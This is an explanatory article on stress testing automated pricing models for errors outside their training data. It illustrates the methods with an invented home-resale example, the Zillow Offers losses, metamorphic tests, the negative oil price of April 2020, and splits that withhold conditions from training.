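# Stress testing automated pricing systems for errors outside their training data

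## What automated pricing systems do and why ordinary tests miss some errors

An automated pricing system is software that sets or proposes prices by applying a statistical model to data about the thing for sale, the customer and the market. Insurers use such systems to quote premiums, airlines to set fares, shops to change shelf prices, and property companies to decide what to bid for a home. Most of the models learn from records of past transactions, and they tend to price well while conditions resemble those in the records. Models are usually tested on cases drawn from the same records as the training cases, so the tests cannot reveal errors that appear only in conditions the records lack. Stress testing runs the system under harsher or stranger conditions than usual to find wrong prices before they cost money.

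### The parts of a pricing system

Most pricing systems have four parts: the inputs; a model that estimates a value, a cost or the demand for a product; a rule that turns the estimate into a price; and limits on that price. The figures in the next three paragraphs are made up to show how the parts fit together.

A company that buys and resells homes gives its pricing model a home's floor area, location and condition, along with recent local sales. The model predicts that the home will resell for $300,000. A rule then subtracts $18,000 for selling and holding costs, $10,000 for repairs and $6,000 for margin, which leaves a bid of $266,000. The system holds any bid above $400,000 until an employee has reviewed it.

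A motor insurer starts with the driver's age, the car, the address and past claims. From these, a model estimates 0.08 claims a year at $7,500 each, an expected cost of $600. A pricing rule then adds 30% for expenses and profit, bringing the price to $780. If the customer paid $700 last year and the insurer caps renewal increases at 10%, the quote falls to $770.

In retail, the model usually estimates demand. A grocer's model might predict 100 sales a day of a bag of coffee at $4.00 and 80 at $4.50. Each bag costs the grocer $3.00, so the rule picks $4.50, which would earn a daily profit of $120 instead of $100. But the system limits price changes to 10% a day, so the new price is $4.40. Shoppers have begun to notice these tools, and PBS News' *Consumer concerns grow as retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (2026) describes anger on social media over "dynamic pricing" and "surveillance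 pricing".

An error can enter at any of the four parts, so a tester who examines only the model will miss errors in the others. People usually choose the limits, for example, with normal conditions in mind. If the grocer's cost for the coffee rose to $5.00 overnight, the 10% limit would allow a price of at most $4.40 on the first day and $4.84 on the second, and the grocer would sell at a loss on both days.

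### What a held-out test measures

The training distribution is the range and mix of conditions in the data the model learned from. For a home-price model, it covers the types of homes sold, their regions, and market conditions when they sold. A condition is out-of-distribution when the training data contain few or no examples of it.

Developers commonly check a model by setting aside a random part of the data, perhaps a fifth of the sales, and fitting the model to the rest. They then compare its predictions with the prices in the part they set aside. This held-out test helps detect a model that has memorised its training cases and does badly on others. A good score is evidence that the model will price new cases well if they come from the same mix as the data.

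Random selection, however, gives both parts of the data the same mix and the same gaps. If no month in the records had prices falling by more than half a percent, neither part contains such a month. Two models that agree at every growth rate in the records but disagree widely outside them will get identical held-out scores, whichever sales the developers set aside, so the scores can't show which model would be more accurate in a crash. Adding another million sales from the same months would not help, and neither would cross-validation, which repeats the test with a different part set aside each time.

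Conditions can depart from the training distribution in two main ways. Statisticians write *x* for the inputs and *y* for the realised price, and split their joint distribution into two factors:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*)

In **covariate shift**, the first factor changes and the second does not. The system receives inputs that were rare or absent in its training data, such as a new region or a much faster fall in prices, but a given set of inputs still implies the same price. In **concept shift**, the second factor changes, so inputs that may look familiar now go with different prices. For example, the premium for a flat with a home office was different in the summer of 2020 than in 2019, even though the floor plan would not have shown the change.

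Real disruptions often bring both covariate shift and concept shift, and the label depends partly on which inputs the model has. If a jump in mortgage rates pushes prices down, a model that takes the mortgage rate as an input receives an unfamiliar value, which is covariate shift. A model without that input receives ordinary-looking data but produces wrong prices, which is concept shift. The second model's owner gets less warning, because a check on the inputs finds nothing odd.

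### An invented example: homes resold after four months

The firm and figures in this example are invented. The firm buys homes, makes minor repairs and resells each one after four months. To decide what to bid, it uses a model to forecast the resale price from the home's current value and the current monthly growth in local prices. In the training data, monthly local growth ranged from -0.5% to +1.5%.

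A pricing error is a price that differs from a reference value, or breaks a stated rule, by more than a set tolerance. The hypothetical firm uses the actual resale price as its reference value and counts an error when the predicted price is more than 5% above it.

Suppose the firm builds its model from decision trees, a common choice for tabular data. A decision tree uses yes-or-no questions (is growth below 0%? is the home larger than 150 square metres?) to sort the training cases into small groups. Its prediction for a new home is the average of the group that home falls into. If the tree has no growth threshold below 0%, months with growth of -0.5%, -2% and -10% all give the same answers to the questions about growth, so they lead to the same forecast. Random forests and boosted trees, which average or add up many trees, also give forecasts that stay flat once growth moves outside the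 range of the training data.

The invented firm's model therefore treats any growth below -0.5% as -0.5%. (This is slightly kind to the model, since the average of the lowest group would normally lie a little above its lowest member.) At -2% a month, the model multiplies today's value by 0.995⁴, or 0.980, while the market multiplies it by 0.98⁴, or 0.922. The ratio of the two is 1.063, so the model over-predicts by 6.3%. For a home worth $300,000 on the day of the forecast, the error grows like this:

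| Monthly price growth | Tree model's prediction | Realised price after four months | Over-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.5% | $294,045 | $294,045 | 0% |
| -1.0% | $294,045 | $288,179 | 2.0% |
| -1.5% | $294,045 | $282,401 | 4.1% |
| -2.0% | $294,045 | $276,710 | 6.3% |
| -3.0% | $294,045 | $265,588 | 10.7% |

The model crosses the tolerance when (0.995 / (1 + *g*))⁴ equals 1.05, which happens at a growth rate *g* of about -1.7% a month. Between -0.5% and -1.7%, the model is already out-of-distribution and wrong, but not by enough to count as an error.

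A linear model instead fits a straight line to the relation between growth and resale price and extends that line to any growth rate. In this case the true relation is nearly straight over this range, so the model's prediction at -2% growth is within half a percent of the realised price.

The linear model is right only because the relation held. Suppose that buyers hesitate in a falling market, and the firm's homes take seven months to sell instead of four. The same reading of -2% now implies a much larger fall, which is a concept shift, and the linear model over-predicts by nearly 6%, again exceeding the tolerance. The firm could not have determined from the training data whether the linear relation would hold below -0.5%.

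The held-out test compares the two models only on months between -0.5% and +1.5%, where both do well, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. It might even favour the trees, which are good at picking up irregular effects of size, age and neighbourhood.

The tree model is also flat at the top of its range. If local prices rose by 3% a month, the model would treat the growth as 1.5% and predict a resale price 5.7% below the realised one. The invented firm does not count this as an error, because it loses no money on homes it owns. But it would bid too low and lose homes to other buyers, which would tempt it to raise its bids by hand.

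### Zillow Offers

In 2018 Zillow, which runs a heavily used American property website, began buying homes directly from their owners, renovating them and reselling them. The industry calls this iBuying, and Zillow named its program Zillow Offers. Shareholders who later sued the company described how it set its offers, and the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington recounts their description in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2022). The process began with the Zestimate, Zillow's published estimate of a home's current value, which a pricing expert adjusted. Computer models then estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime, and Zillow made its offer. In February 2021 Zillow introduced a version of this process without the expert in some markets.

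The business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead. In its earnings call for the third quarter of 2021, Zillow (2021) said it had tested its ability to do this with historical data and simulations. It had planned to stay within 2% of breaking even on its homes. Instead, it went from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth, a swing of about 12 percentage points compared with a planned range of 4.

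On 2 November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Zillow (2021) reported writing down its stock of homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. It forecast a further $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to take over. Its stock had grown quickly in the third quarter, when it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public's *Zillow will stop buying and renovating homes*.

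The further losses were smaller than Zillow had forecast in November 2021, because homes resold for more than it expected. Zillow (2022) reported a fourth-quarter write-down of $93 million in its February 2022 shareholder letter. The price forecast behind the closure was therefore also wrong, this time too low. The homes sold that quarter still lost an average of 619 basis points before interest.

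Zillow attributed its losses to forecasting errors. Rich Barton, the chief executive, told analysts that the company had misjudged future prices in both directions "by much more than we modeled as possible". He cited a pandemic, a frozen market and then an unprecedented rise in prices, but said it would be naive to assume that nothing similar would happen again. According to Allen Parker, the finance chief, the company's forecasts lagged behind rapidly rising prices in the first half of 2021, and Zillow decided to buy faster. In the second half, prices kept rising, but much more slowly, and Zillow found that it had paid more than it could expect to recover.

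The market did not crash. On Parker's account, a change in how fast it was rising was enough to cause problems for Zillow. This account fits both kinds of shift, because growth rates first moved outside the historical record, and then a month of strong growth no longer predicted more growth. Zillow's models did not necessarily fail in the same way as the invented firm's trees, since the Zestimate was a neural network by the summer of 2021. The cases are comparable because tests on past data had not prepared Zillow for either phase.

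Some outside evidence also suggests that the models were at fault. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) used data on the Zestimate and found that the algorithm's stated confidence dropped abruptly in June 2021, when Zillow released a major update. The paper interprets the drop as a sign that the earlier confidence was excessive. But the Zestimate estimates a home's present value, while Zillow Offers depended on the price some months later, so the finding is only indirect evidence about the failure.

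The shareholders' explanation was bidding policy. As the court set out in 2022, they alleged that Zillow was missing its targets for buying homes and started a programme called Project Ketchup, in which managers added "overlays" to the prices that the algorithm and the company's analysts had produced. By their account, these raised offers by an average of 400 to 800 basis points from about the start of June to August 2021. In a later order in the same case, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington described the allegation as increases of up to 7%, after which purchases more than doubled in a single quarter.

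If those figures are right, the overlays were at least twice the 200-basis-point margin Zillow had allowed itself. Even with an accurate forecast, they would have been enough to push Zillow outside that margin. The fault would then lie in the rule that turns an estimate into a bid, and a stress test of the model alone would have missed it.

The two explanations are hard to separate because the shareholders also allege that Zillow had concluded its models were underestimating the rise in home values. Raising bids manually is a reasonable way to correct a forecast that lags a rising market, but it becomes expensive if the increases stay in place after growth slows.

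Zillow does not seem to dispute that it used manual overlays. According to an appeal ruling reproduced in the appendix to its Supreme Court petition (Zillow, 2026), the company argued that it did not reveal the overlays until later in November 2021, which assumes they existed. That argument does not show how much they cost.

**Renovation capacity** is the third candidate. When Zillow paused its buying on 18 October 2021, two weeks before the closure, it blamed a renovation backlog and shortages of labour and supplies. It also gave capacity as the main reason it missed its third-quarter revenue forecast. Delay makes any forecasting error worse because a home waiting for a contractor is exposed to the market longer than the forecast assumed, as in the seven-month variant of the invented example. The shareholders accept that there was a backlog but say Zillow caused it by asking contractors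 to renovate more homes for less money until many refused the work.

Other iBuyers also had a bad quarter. Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report* put the median markup on homes that iBuyers bought and resold at 1.8%, down from 6.7% the quarter before. This is evidence that Zillow's own decisions were not the only cause, but it is weakened by the fact that Zillow made more than a third of the 27,244 iBuyer purchases that quarter. Sellers also knew their homes better than any of these companies did, and were most likely to accept bids that were too high.

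A trial might have clarified some of this, but there will probably not be one. On 5 October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal (KSL, *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*). On 28 October, the company agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle, though a court must still approve the deal (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). Zillow admitted no wrongdoing (Stempel, *Zillow va verser 212,5 millions de dollars pour régler un recours collectif*). The judge had to assume the shareholders' allegations were true when issuing the 2022 order, so the order is not a finding that they were. The case was about what Zillow told its investors, so even a verdict might have left the causes of the loss unmeasured.

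The prices at which a home was bought and sold may not show whether the pricing model made an error. In *Zillow's $6 billion home flipping business was a disaster*, Lambert (2022) used public records to trace one home outside Cincinnati. The owners asked $338,500 in the summer of 2021. Zillow paid $350,000, relisted the home almost at once for $366,000, and sold it three months later for $329,000. Either a forecast that was too high or a sound forecast with an overlay of a few percent would produce that record. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the model's original forecast, the size of any overlay and the time the home spent waiting, for this home and thousands of others, and quarterly totals don't include those details.

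## Defining a pricing error when the right price is unknown

Anyone investigating the Cincinnati home has to work backwards from two sale prices. A tester is better placed because they can define an error before the system sets any prices. To do so, they must decide where the system may operate, how far off a price must be to matter, and whether pricing too high costs the firm as much as pricing too low.

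### The operating range

The operating range is the stated set of conditions in which a firm has approved the system to set prices. It can be wider or narrower than the training distribution. The invented home-resale firm has records from months when local price growth was between -0.5% and +1.5%, but its managers might want to keep buying through a slump. If they choose a range of -3% to +3%, the tester has to examine growth rates that are not in the records. The tree model's errors begin at about -1.7%, inside the range, so the managers must either fix the model or stop automated bidding before growth drops that far.

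A range needs to account for combinations of inputs, because growth, region, type of home and time to sell can each lie within their usual limits while the combination is new. For example, a firm that has bought only city flats and country houses has no experience of country flats.

### From a money loss to a tolerance

The tolerance should follow from what the firm can afford to lose. Suppose the invented firm sets its bids like the home buyer in the earlier example, who subtracted $28,000 for costs and $6,000 for margin from the forecast resale price. If the forecast is right, the firm earns its margin. Every dollar by which the forecast exceeds the realised price reduces that profit:

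profit = margin − (forecast − realised price)

Suppose also that the firm holds 1,000 homes and can afford to lose $9 million. A falling market affects all the homes at once, so the firm cannot rely on gains on some to cover losses on others, and it can afford to lose only $9,000 a home. If a home resells for $300,000, the forecast can therefore be too high by the $6,000 margin plus the $9,000 loss. The total of $15,000 is 5% of the resale price, which is the tolerance the firm adopted.

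The same arithmetic gives the cost of other misses on a home that resells for $300,000:

| Forecast | Bid | Result for the invented firm |
|---|---|---|
| 15% too high | $311,000 | Loses $39,000 |
| 5% too high | $281,000 | Loses $9,000 |
| 2% too high | $272,000 | Breaks even |
| Correct | $266,000 | Earns $6,000 |
| 5% too low | $251,000 | Earns $21,000 if the seller accepts; otherwise forgoes $6,000 |

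The firm counts a forecast as an error only if it is too high, because the loss from a high forecast has no obvious maximum, while a low forecast costs the firm at most the $6,000 it would have earned. If the firm had a large staff to pay whether or not it bought homes, it might add a second, looser limit for forecasts that are too low.

For a seller, pricing too low is costlier than pricing too high. An insurer that quotes too little attracts customers and loses money on each of them, while one that quotes too much mostly loses business.

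A percentage tolerance suits homes better than a fixed sum, because the absolute errors of valuation models tend to grow with the price. *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction* (2023) notes this pattern, and also mentions influences on a sale that are hard to predict, such as the weather around the open house and buyers' bidding strategies. A useful tolerance can't be narrower than the variation these influences cause. If chance alone commonly moved resale prices by 4% either way, a tolerance of 2% would flag many sound forecasts.

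### Reference checks and what they miss

So far the tester has been able to compare the forecast with a realised price, but an invented scenario has no realised price. Suppose the tester asks for a forecast with prices falling by 3% a month, and the firm has never sold a home in such a market. The firm then has no sale prices to check the forecast against. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is a source of correct answers. The tester has to use reference checks instead, which are ways of judging a price wrong without knowing the true one.

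For conditions that do occur, the firm can wait to see what the homes sell for. Sale prices are the most direct evidence, but they take four months to arrive and are affected by the chance element just described. They are also available only for homes the firm bought. Since sellers are more likely to accept a bid that is too high, over-predictions will be more common among those homes than among all the homes the system priced.

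An **independent model** can give an immediate answer, even for an invented scenario. At -2% growth, the firm's tree and linear models disagree by more than 6%, so at least one must be wrong, though the gap does not show which. The second model is useful only to the extent that its data or method differs from the first's. Two tree models trained on the same sales would have made nearly the same forecasts, and the tester would have seen no problem.

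The tester can also check **rules that hold for any sound price**. For example, a larger but otherwise identical home should not be priced lower. This is a monotonicity rule, meaning that raising one input must never lower the output. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, list house prices and insurance premiums among the uses of such rules and show that a model can break one even when its training data do not. In their example, a bank has records of five customers, and a longer contract never goes with a smaller loan. A decision tree reproduces all five decisions, but it lowers the loan from "high" to "medium" when the contract is lengthened from 9 to 10 for a customer with an income of $30,000 and no children. None of the five records was close enough to that customer to prevent the error.

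Another rule is that related prices should not offer a riskless profit. A futures contract fixes a price now for delivery in a later month. If oil for June costs more than oil for May plus a month's storage and interest, a trader can buy the May oil, store it, deliver it in June and keep the difference. Traders who do this narrow the gap between the two prices.

The rule assumes that someone can carry out the trade. *Trading in NYMEX WTI Crude Oil Futures Contract* (2020), an interim staff report from the US futures regulator, the CFTC, reports that the gap between the May and June prices widened from $6.76 to $58.06 a barrel on 20 April 2020. Storage at the delivery point was almost full, so a trader without a tank could not collect the profit. The rule is even less useful for homes, because nobody can buy a house in one town and deliver it in another.

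**Expert judgment** covers cases for which the tester has no rule. For example, an appraiser can judge whether a forecast for an imagined crash is plausible. But appraisers have mostly worked in the same markets that supplied the training data, and the data do not always support their beliefs. *The Apartment Shortage* (2020), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, found that train stations had no significant effect on apartment prices. This surprised the researchers, who suspected that noise, parking and other features that are hard to control for were hiding the effect. An appraiser who rejected a model for ignoring stations could therefore have been right that buyers like being near them but wrong about the model's prices. Asking for the expert's figure before revealing the model's also helps.

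### A metamorphic test on the home-resale model

A metamorphic test changes an input in a way whose effect on the price is known, then compares the prices before and after. The tester does not need the correct value of either. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) credits the idea to T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu, who proposed it in 1998, and points out that one rule can check any number of generated cases. For a model *M* and any two inputs *x* and *x′*, the rule has the form:

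if R_in(*x*, *x′*) holds, then R_out(*M*(*x*), *M*(*x′*)) must hold

R_in describes the change to the input and R_out the relation that the two prices must then have.

For example, a tester at the invented firm might take a home worth $300,000 today and get one forecast with monthly growth set to -1% and another with it set to -2%, leaving all other inputs alone. Over four months, the second forecast should come out at (0.98/0.99)⁴, or 0.960, times the first, which is about 4% lower. To allow some slack, the tester requires a drop of at least 3%. The linear model passes with a drop of about 4%, but the tree model fails because it gives the same forecast both times.

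Whether the tree model passes depends on the exact wording of the rule. Sharma and Wehrheim's definition of monotonicity allows the two outputs to be equal. A tester who followed it would write that a steeper fall in the market must never raise the forecast, and the tree model would pass.

A model can also pass a well-written rule and still be wrong. *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on a tool for testing learned decision policies, notes that metamorphic rules are necessary but not sufficient for correctness. For example, when homes start taking seven months to sell, the linear model's forecasts are too high, but it still passes because both forecasts assume four months.

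Suppose the tester adds the rule that one more bedroom never lowers the forecast. They change a 90-square-metre home from three bedrooms to four, and the forecast falls by 2%, which breaks the rule. But the floor area is unchanged, so the fourth bedroom has to take its space from the other rooms. Rasmussen and Zuehlke, in *The Evaluation of Residential Living Space*, point out that floor area and the number of rooms together determine room size, which matters a great deal to a home's value. Buyers may well pay less for four cramped bedrooms than for three decent ones, in which case the error is in the rule rather than the model. The tester can fix the rule by adding floor area, say 12 square metres, along with the bedroom.

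Some test rules fail only in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose the tester had required the forecast to drop by 3% to 5% when monthly price growth fell from -1% to -2%. That range assumes homes sell in four months. A model that correctly predicted that homes would take seven months to sell at -2% would lower its forecast by 9.6%, and the test would wrongly flag it.

The weak point of the method is therefore where its rules come from. People guess the rules, mine them from data or crowd-source them, so their validity is uncertain, according to *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026). For homes, a tester could start from *The Composition of Hedonic Pricing Models* (Sirmans, Macpherson and Zietz, 2005), which reviews studies of how individual features affect selling prices and finds, for example, that being in a gated community raises them. But an average effect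 in past sales is only a candidate rule, and it may not hold in a market crash.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, propose a way to screen candidate rules. They admit a rule only if it has a stated basis, its preconditions hold, the changed case remains comparable with the original, and the tolerance exceeds the measurement error. When a test fails, they distinguish a fault in the model from a rule applied where it is not valid. For example, their screening rejected a rule about incompressible flow when they moved to a case in which the air compresses. Their models simulate physics rather than set prices, but the problem is similar.

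Even imperfect rules can find faults that ordinary tests miss. *Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster* (2019) applied 19 rules to a forecasting application already in use and found 8 issues, although the application had been through the usual training and validation. In a separate trial, the rules caught 29 of 44 planted bugs.

### The oil price below zero

On 20 April 2020, the main futures contract for West Texas Intermediate (WTI), a benchmark grade of American crude oil, traded below zero for the first time in its 37-year history. Almost everyone had assumed that its price would stay positive. The contract covers 1,000 barrels for delivery at Cushing, Oklahoma. The pandemic was cutting demand, and the tanks at Cushing were nearly full. CFTC staff found that the contract for May delivery opened at $17.73 a barrel, fell as low as -$40.32 and settled at -$37.63. At prices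 below zero, sellers were paying buyers to take the contracts. A buyer who held one contract from the opening to the settlement lost $55,360.

CME Group, the exchange's owner, had prepared for this. On 3 April, its *Changes to Price and Strike Price Eligibility Flags for Certain Energy Products* (2020) marked oil contracts as eligible for negative prices, though CME Group would still reject negative orders for the time being, with the message "Price must be greater than zero". On 8 April its clearing house, CME Clearing (2020), published a plan for options on oil. Many option-pricing models use the logarithm of the oil price, and a negative number has no real logarithm. If oil for any month settled between $8 and $11, CME Clearing might switch to the Bachelier model, which doesn't use logarithms, and below $8 it definitely would. A week later, CME Clearing's *Testing Opportunities in CME's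 "New Release" Environment for Negative Prices and Strikes* (2020) invited firms to try negative prices in a test environment.

The $8 limit is a real example of an operating range with a planned response at its edge. But the May contract closed at $18.27 on Friday 17 April and settled at -$37.63 on Monday 20 April, crossing the whole band from $11 to $8 in a single session. The new model took effect on 22 April, according to CME Clearing's *Switch to Bachelier Options Pricing Model* (2020). A firm that sets a limit like this needs to estimate how far conditions could move before its response is in place.

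Interactive Brokers, an online broker, knew negative prices were possible and had begun to change and test its software, but had not finished by 20 April. The regulator's order, *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (CFTC, 2021), describes what happened next. The broker's price feed was in effect applying a reference check, and it wrongly rejected the negative prices as errors, so customers could not see them. Customers also could not place orders with negative limits. The system overstated the value of accounts that held oil contracts, so it did not try to close positions it would normally have closed.

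The order describes a second fault, in the margin, which is the deposit customers needed before buying. The system required either the broker's normal margin, $8,462.50 on one type of contract that day, or the full value of the contract, whichever was lower. This is reasonable if prices cannot go below zero, because a buyer then cannot lose more than the contract is worth. But as the price of oil approached zero, so did the required margin. At $2.50 a barrel, a contract for 1,000 barrels would have needed only $2,500. Customers were able to open more than three times as many contracts as the normal margin would have allowed.

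Interactive Brokers put its customers' losses at more than $82.57 million and said it had compensated 272 of them, an average of about $304,000 each. The CFTC ordered $82.57 million in restitution, which it treated as already paid, and a $1.75 million penalty, reduced because the firm cooperated. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings. Bloomberg (2021) reported that the firm said it had paid customers $102 million in all.

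A tester who looked only at the history of WTI would have found no negative price, but other energy markets had already had them. The CFTC staff cite natural gas in West Texas in March 2019 and electricity in Europe two months later. Comparing WTI with other oil prices on the day it went negative would have given only limited confirmation. Two sour crude indices also went negative, but they follow WTI closely, so a false WTI price could have pulled them down too.

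### Average error and costly corner cases

A system that rejected negative oil prices would have scored almost perfectly on average over those 37 years. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, object to relying on such averages because the usual tests give every case and every failure the same weight. They argue that a model that is right 99% of the time may therefore have severe faults hidden in the other 1%. They recommend designing tests for the corner cases that matter in a particular task and ranking failures by the harm they would do.

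Suppose the invented firm buys 1,000 homes every four months and is choosing between two models. Model A over-predicts by 2% in every four-month period. Model B over-predicts by 1% in 95 periods out of 100 and by 15% in the other five, which are slumps. Model B has the lower average error, 1.7% against 2%. If the homes resell for $300,000 each, the firm earns an average of $900 a home with model B and breaks even with model A. But in a slump it loses $39,000 a home with model B, or $39 million in all, and it can afford to lose only $9 million.

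On these figures the firm should avoid model B. But this conclusion depends on the figure of five slumps in 100, and a tester who has invented a slump doesn't know how often it would occur. Berkowitz (1999), in *A Coherent Framework for Stress-Testing*, made this objection to the stress tests banks were then running. A scenario might bankrupt a company and still be too unlikely to matter, so without a probability managers cannot act on the result or rank it against others. He called this "statistical purgatory" and mentioned anecdotal evidence that some firms ignored their stress tests because of it.

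Berkowitz proposes giving each scenario a probability, subjective if necessary, and combining the stress scenarios and the ordinary ones in a single model. The model draws conditions from the stress distribution with that probability, α, and from the usual distribution with probability 1 − α. This gives the firm one forecast of its losses, which it can later compare with its actual losses. He concedes that choosing α is a judgment, but thinks that having to write it down imposes some discipline.

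A rough estimate of the probability of a slump is enough for many decisions, even though the ranking of the models depends on it. Model B earns $3,000 a home in ordinary periods and loses $39,000 in a slump, so its average profit falls below model A's only if slumps come more often than one period in 14. But even if slumps come in only one period out of 20, so that model B has the higher average profit, the firm should expect model B to ruin it within about seven years, and no average profit makes up for that. If the probability were one in 10,000, the expected wait would be more than 3,000 years, and the managers could reasonably choose model B. Rostamzadeh and colleagues are right that the tester should look for the slump even though it barely affects the average, but the managers need at least a rough idea of its probability to decide what to do about it.

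## Testing on conditions withheld from training

The comparison of models A and B assumed that their errors in a slump were known. A firm whose records contain no slump has to estimate those errors some other way, and it can start by treating a condition it does have on record as if it were new. The tester removes every case of that condition from the training data, retrains the model, and compares its forecasts for those cases with the actual prices. Because those prices are already on record, the tester does not need a rule or a second model to judge the forecasts.

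### The procedure on the home-resale model

A withheld condition is a period, region or kind of case that the tester removes from the training data and keeps for testing. Suppose the invented home-resale firm has records of 20,000 sales, and 5,000 of them come from months when local prices grew by less than 0.5%. The tester removes those 5,000, retrains the tree model on the other 15,000, and uses it to forecast the resale prices of the homes in the removed sales.

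When growth is below +0.5%, the lowest rate left in its training data, the retrained tree model predicts prices as if growth were +0.5%. Its predictions are 2.0% too high when growth is zero and 4.1% too high when growth is -0.5%. The linear model, retrained on the same 15,000 sales, predicts prices within 0.2% of the realised ones. The ordinary held-out test could not distinguish between the two models.

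Some of the tree model's loss might come from having fewer training cases, and homes may be harder to price in slow months whatever the model has seen. To check, the tester trains a comparison model after removing 5,000 sales at random, then scores it on the removed sales that come from slow months, about 1,250 of them. The comparison model has as much training data as the first model and is tested on the same kind of sale, but it has learned from the other 3,750 or so slow-month sales. If it over-predicts by 0.1% on average and the first model by 2.0%, the missing condition explains nearly all of the difference.

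Leaving chance variation aside, none of these misses is a pricing error, because all are within the firm's 5% tolerance. A tester who recorded only passes and failures would report no errors and overlook the trend in the sizes of the misses. Over-prediction rises by about 4% for each percentage point that growth falls below the edge of the remaining data. If this pattern continues below the real edge of -0.5%, the full model will reach the tolerance about 1.2 points further down, at -1.7%, which agrees with the earlier calculation.

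A tester with no particular condition in mind can let a program choose which one to withhold. *Evaluating robustness of tabular models under meta-features based shifts* proposes searching the existing data for the training and test split whose two parts differ most in their overall characteristics. Testers can also use withheld conditions to check whether prediction intervals still contain the actual price as often as they should, or to measure how well a detector identifies unfamiliar inputs, as *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) does on 14 datasets.

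### Choosing a split and closing its leaks

A leak is information about the withheld cases that reaches the model during training and makes the test too easy. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets that researchers use to compare models and found leaks in 11, caused by faulty preparation, near-duplicate cases or unsuitable splits. They also judged that 53 of the datasets might drift over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to split them by date.

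**Splitting by time** means training on earlier cases and testing on later ones. The invented firm forecasts prices four months ahead, so a home it bought in March has a resale price from July. If the test period starts on 1 June, training on that home gives the model prices from the test period. The tester should train only on homes that had resold by 1 June, because the firm could not have known later resale prices on that day. Price indices can also leak later information, because publishers often revise them as more sales come in. The tester should therefore use the index figure that was available on the forecast date.

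Rubachev and colleagues built a benchmark of eight industrial datasets split by time, including one of house prices and one on whether customers accept an insurance plan. Models ranked differently on these splits than on random ones, and XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree model, had a smaller lead. A firm that chooses its model on a random split may therefore miss the one that best predicts next year's prices.

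The way a developer divides the remaining data also affects the result. Developers usually set aside a validation part, which they use to choose a model's settings, and train on the rest. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept the later test period of the same benchmark fixed and changed only this division. When the validation part held the most recent cases, the model never trained on them, which left a gap between its training data and the test period. A random validation part gave better but unstable scores. Cai and Ye's own time-based division, which reduces the gap, scored about as well as the random one and was more stable. A tester should therefore retrain the model exactly as the firm does. Otherwise, a poor score might come mostly from a few missing months of recent data rather than from the withheld condition.

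**Splitting by region** shows how a model might perform in a city the firm has not yet entered. The usual leak is an input computed from all the firm's data at once, which gives the model information about the withheld sales. For example, the average sale price within five kilometres of a home includes withheld sales if the home is near the boundary, and a national price index also includes them. Even without these leaks, the test is easier than a real expansion if the training and test data cover the same months, because the model has already learned what the market was like in that period.

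**Splitting by price band** can bias the test if the tester uses the resale price. Suppose the invented firm withholds every home that resold for more than $600,000. A home worth $590,000 that fetched $610,000 falls into the test, while one worth $610,000 that fetched $590,000 stays in the training data. The withheld group then contains too many homes that sold for more than they were worth, so even a perfect model would seem to underprice them. The tester can avoid this by defining the band with something known before the sale, such as floor area or the valuation on the day of the bid.

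The tester can also withhold a crisis period from the middle of the records and train on the years before and after it. However, the later records can reveal what happened during the crisis. For example, a home's previous sale price or its price growth over the past twelve months, as recorded in 2010, can show how far prices fell in 2009. Training only on the years before the crisis is safer but leaves less data. It also doesn't remove the influence of what the developers know about the crisis. If they added an input because it would have predicted the last crash, that crash is not a new condition for the model, even when its records are withheld.

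Developers can spoil any of these splits by using the withheld cases to choose the model's settings. In an experiment described below, researchers trained models on Californians and tested them on Puerto Ricans. Choosing settings for their accuracy in Puerto Rico raised the scores of several methods substantially. Choosing them this way is sensible when building a model for Puerto Rico, but the scores no longer show how the model would do somewhere new.

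### Models that tie on held-out data

A withheld-condition test examines a retrained model, and retraining can give a different result each time. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the problem. For a model *f*, write the average loss on the training distribution P as:

R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from P

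Here ℓ measures how bad a single prediction is. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models with nearly the same low value of R. A held-out test estimates R, so it cannot be used to distinguish these models. Which one the developer gets depends on arbitrary choices, including the random seed, the number that fixes the random steps in training, such as setting a neural network's starting values.

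D'Amour and colleagues detect underspecification by training the same model several times, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the seed. They check that the versions do equally well on held-out data and then compare them on stress tests. A stress test might compare subgroups, use data from a shifted distribution, or change one case and check how the output changes, much as a metamorphic test does. If some versions do well and others badly, the training procedure is underspecified. If all of them get worse by the same amount, the cause is something they share, such as a misleading pattern in the training data.

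They found such differences in all four areas they tested: computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patients' electronic health records. The health-record models are most like pricing systems, since both use records of individual cases. All four studies used deep learning, so they do not show how much a boosted-tree pricing model would vary with its random seed. But the researchers also give an example from genomics with simpler models, so the problem is not confined to large networks.

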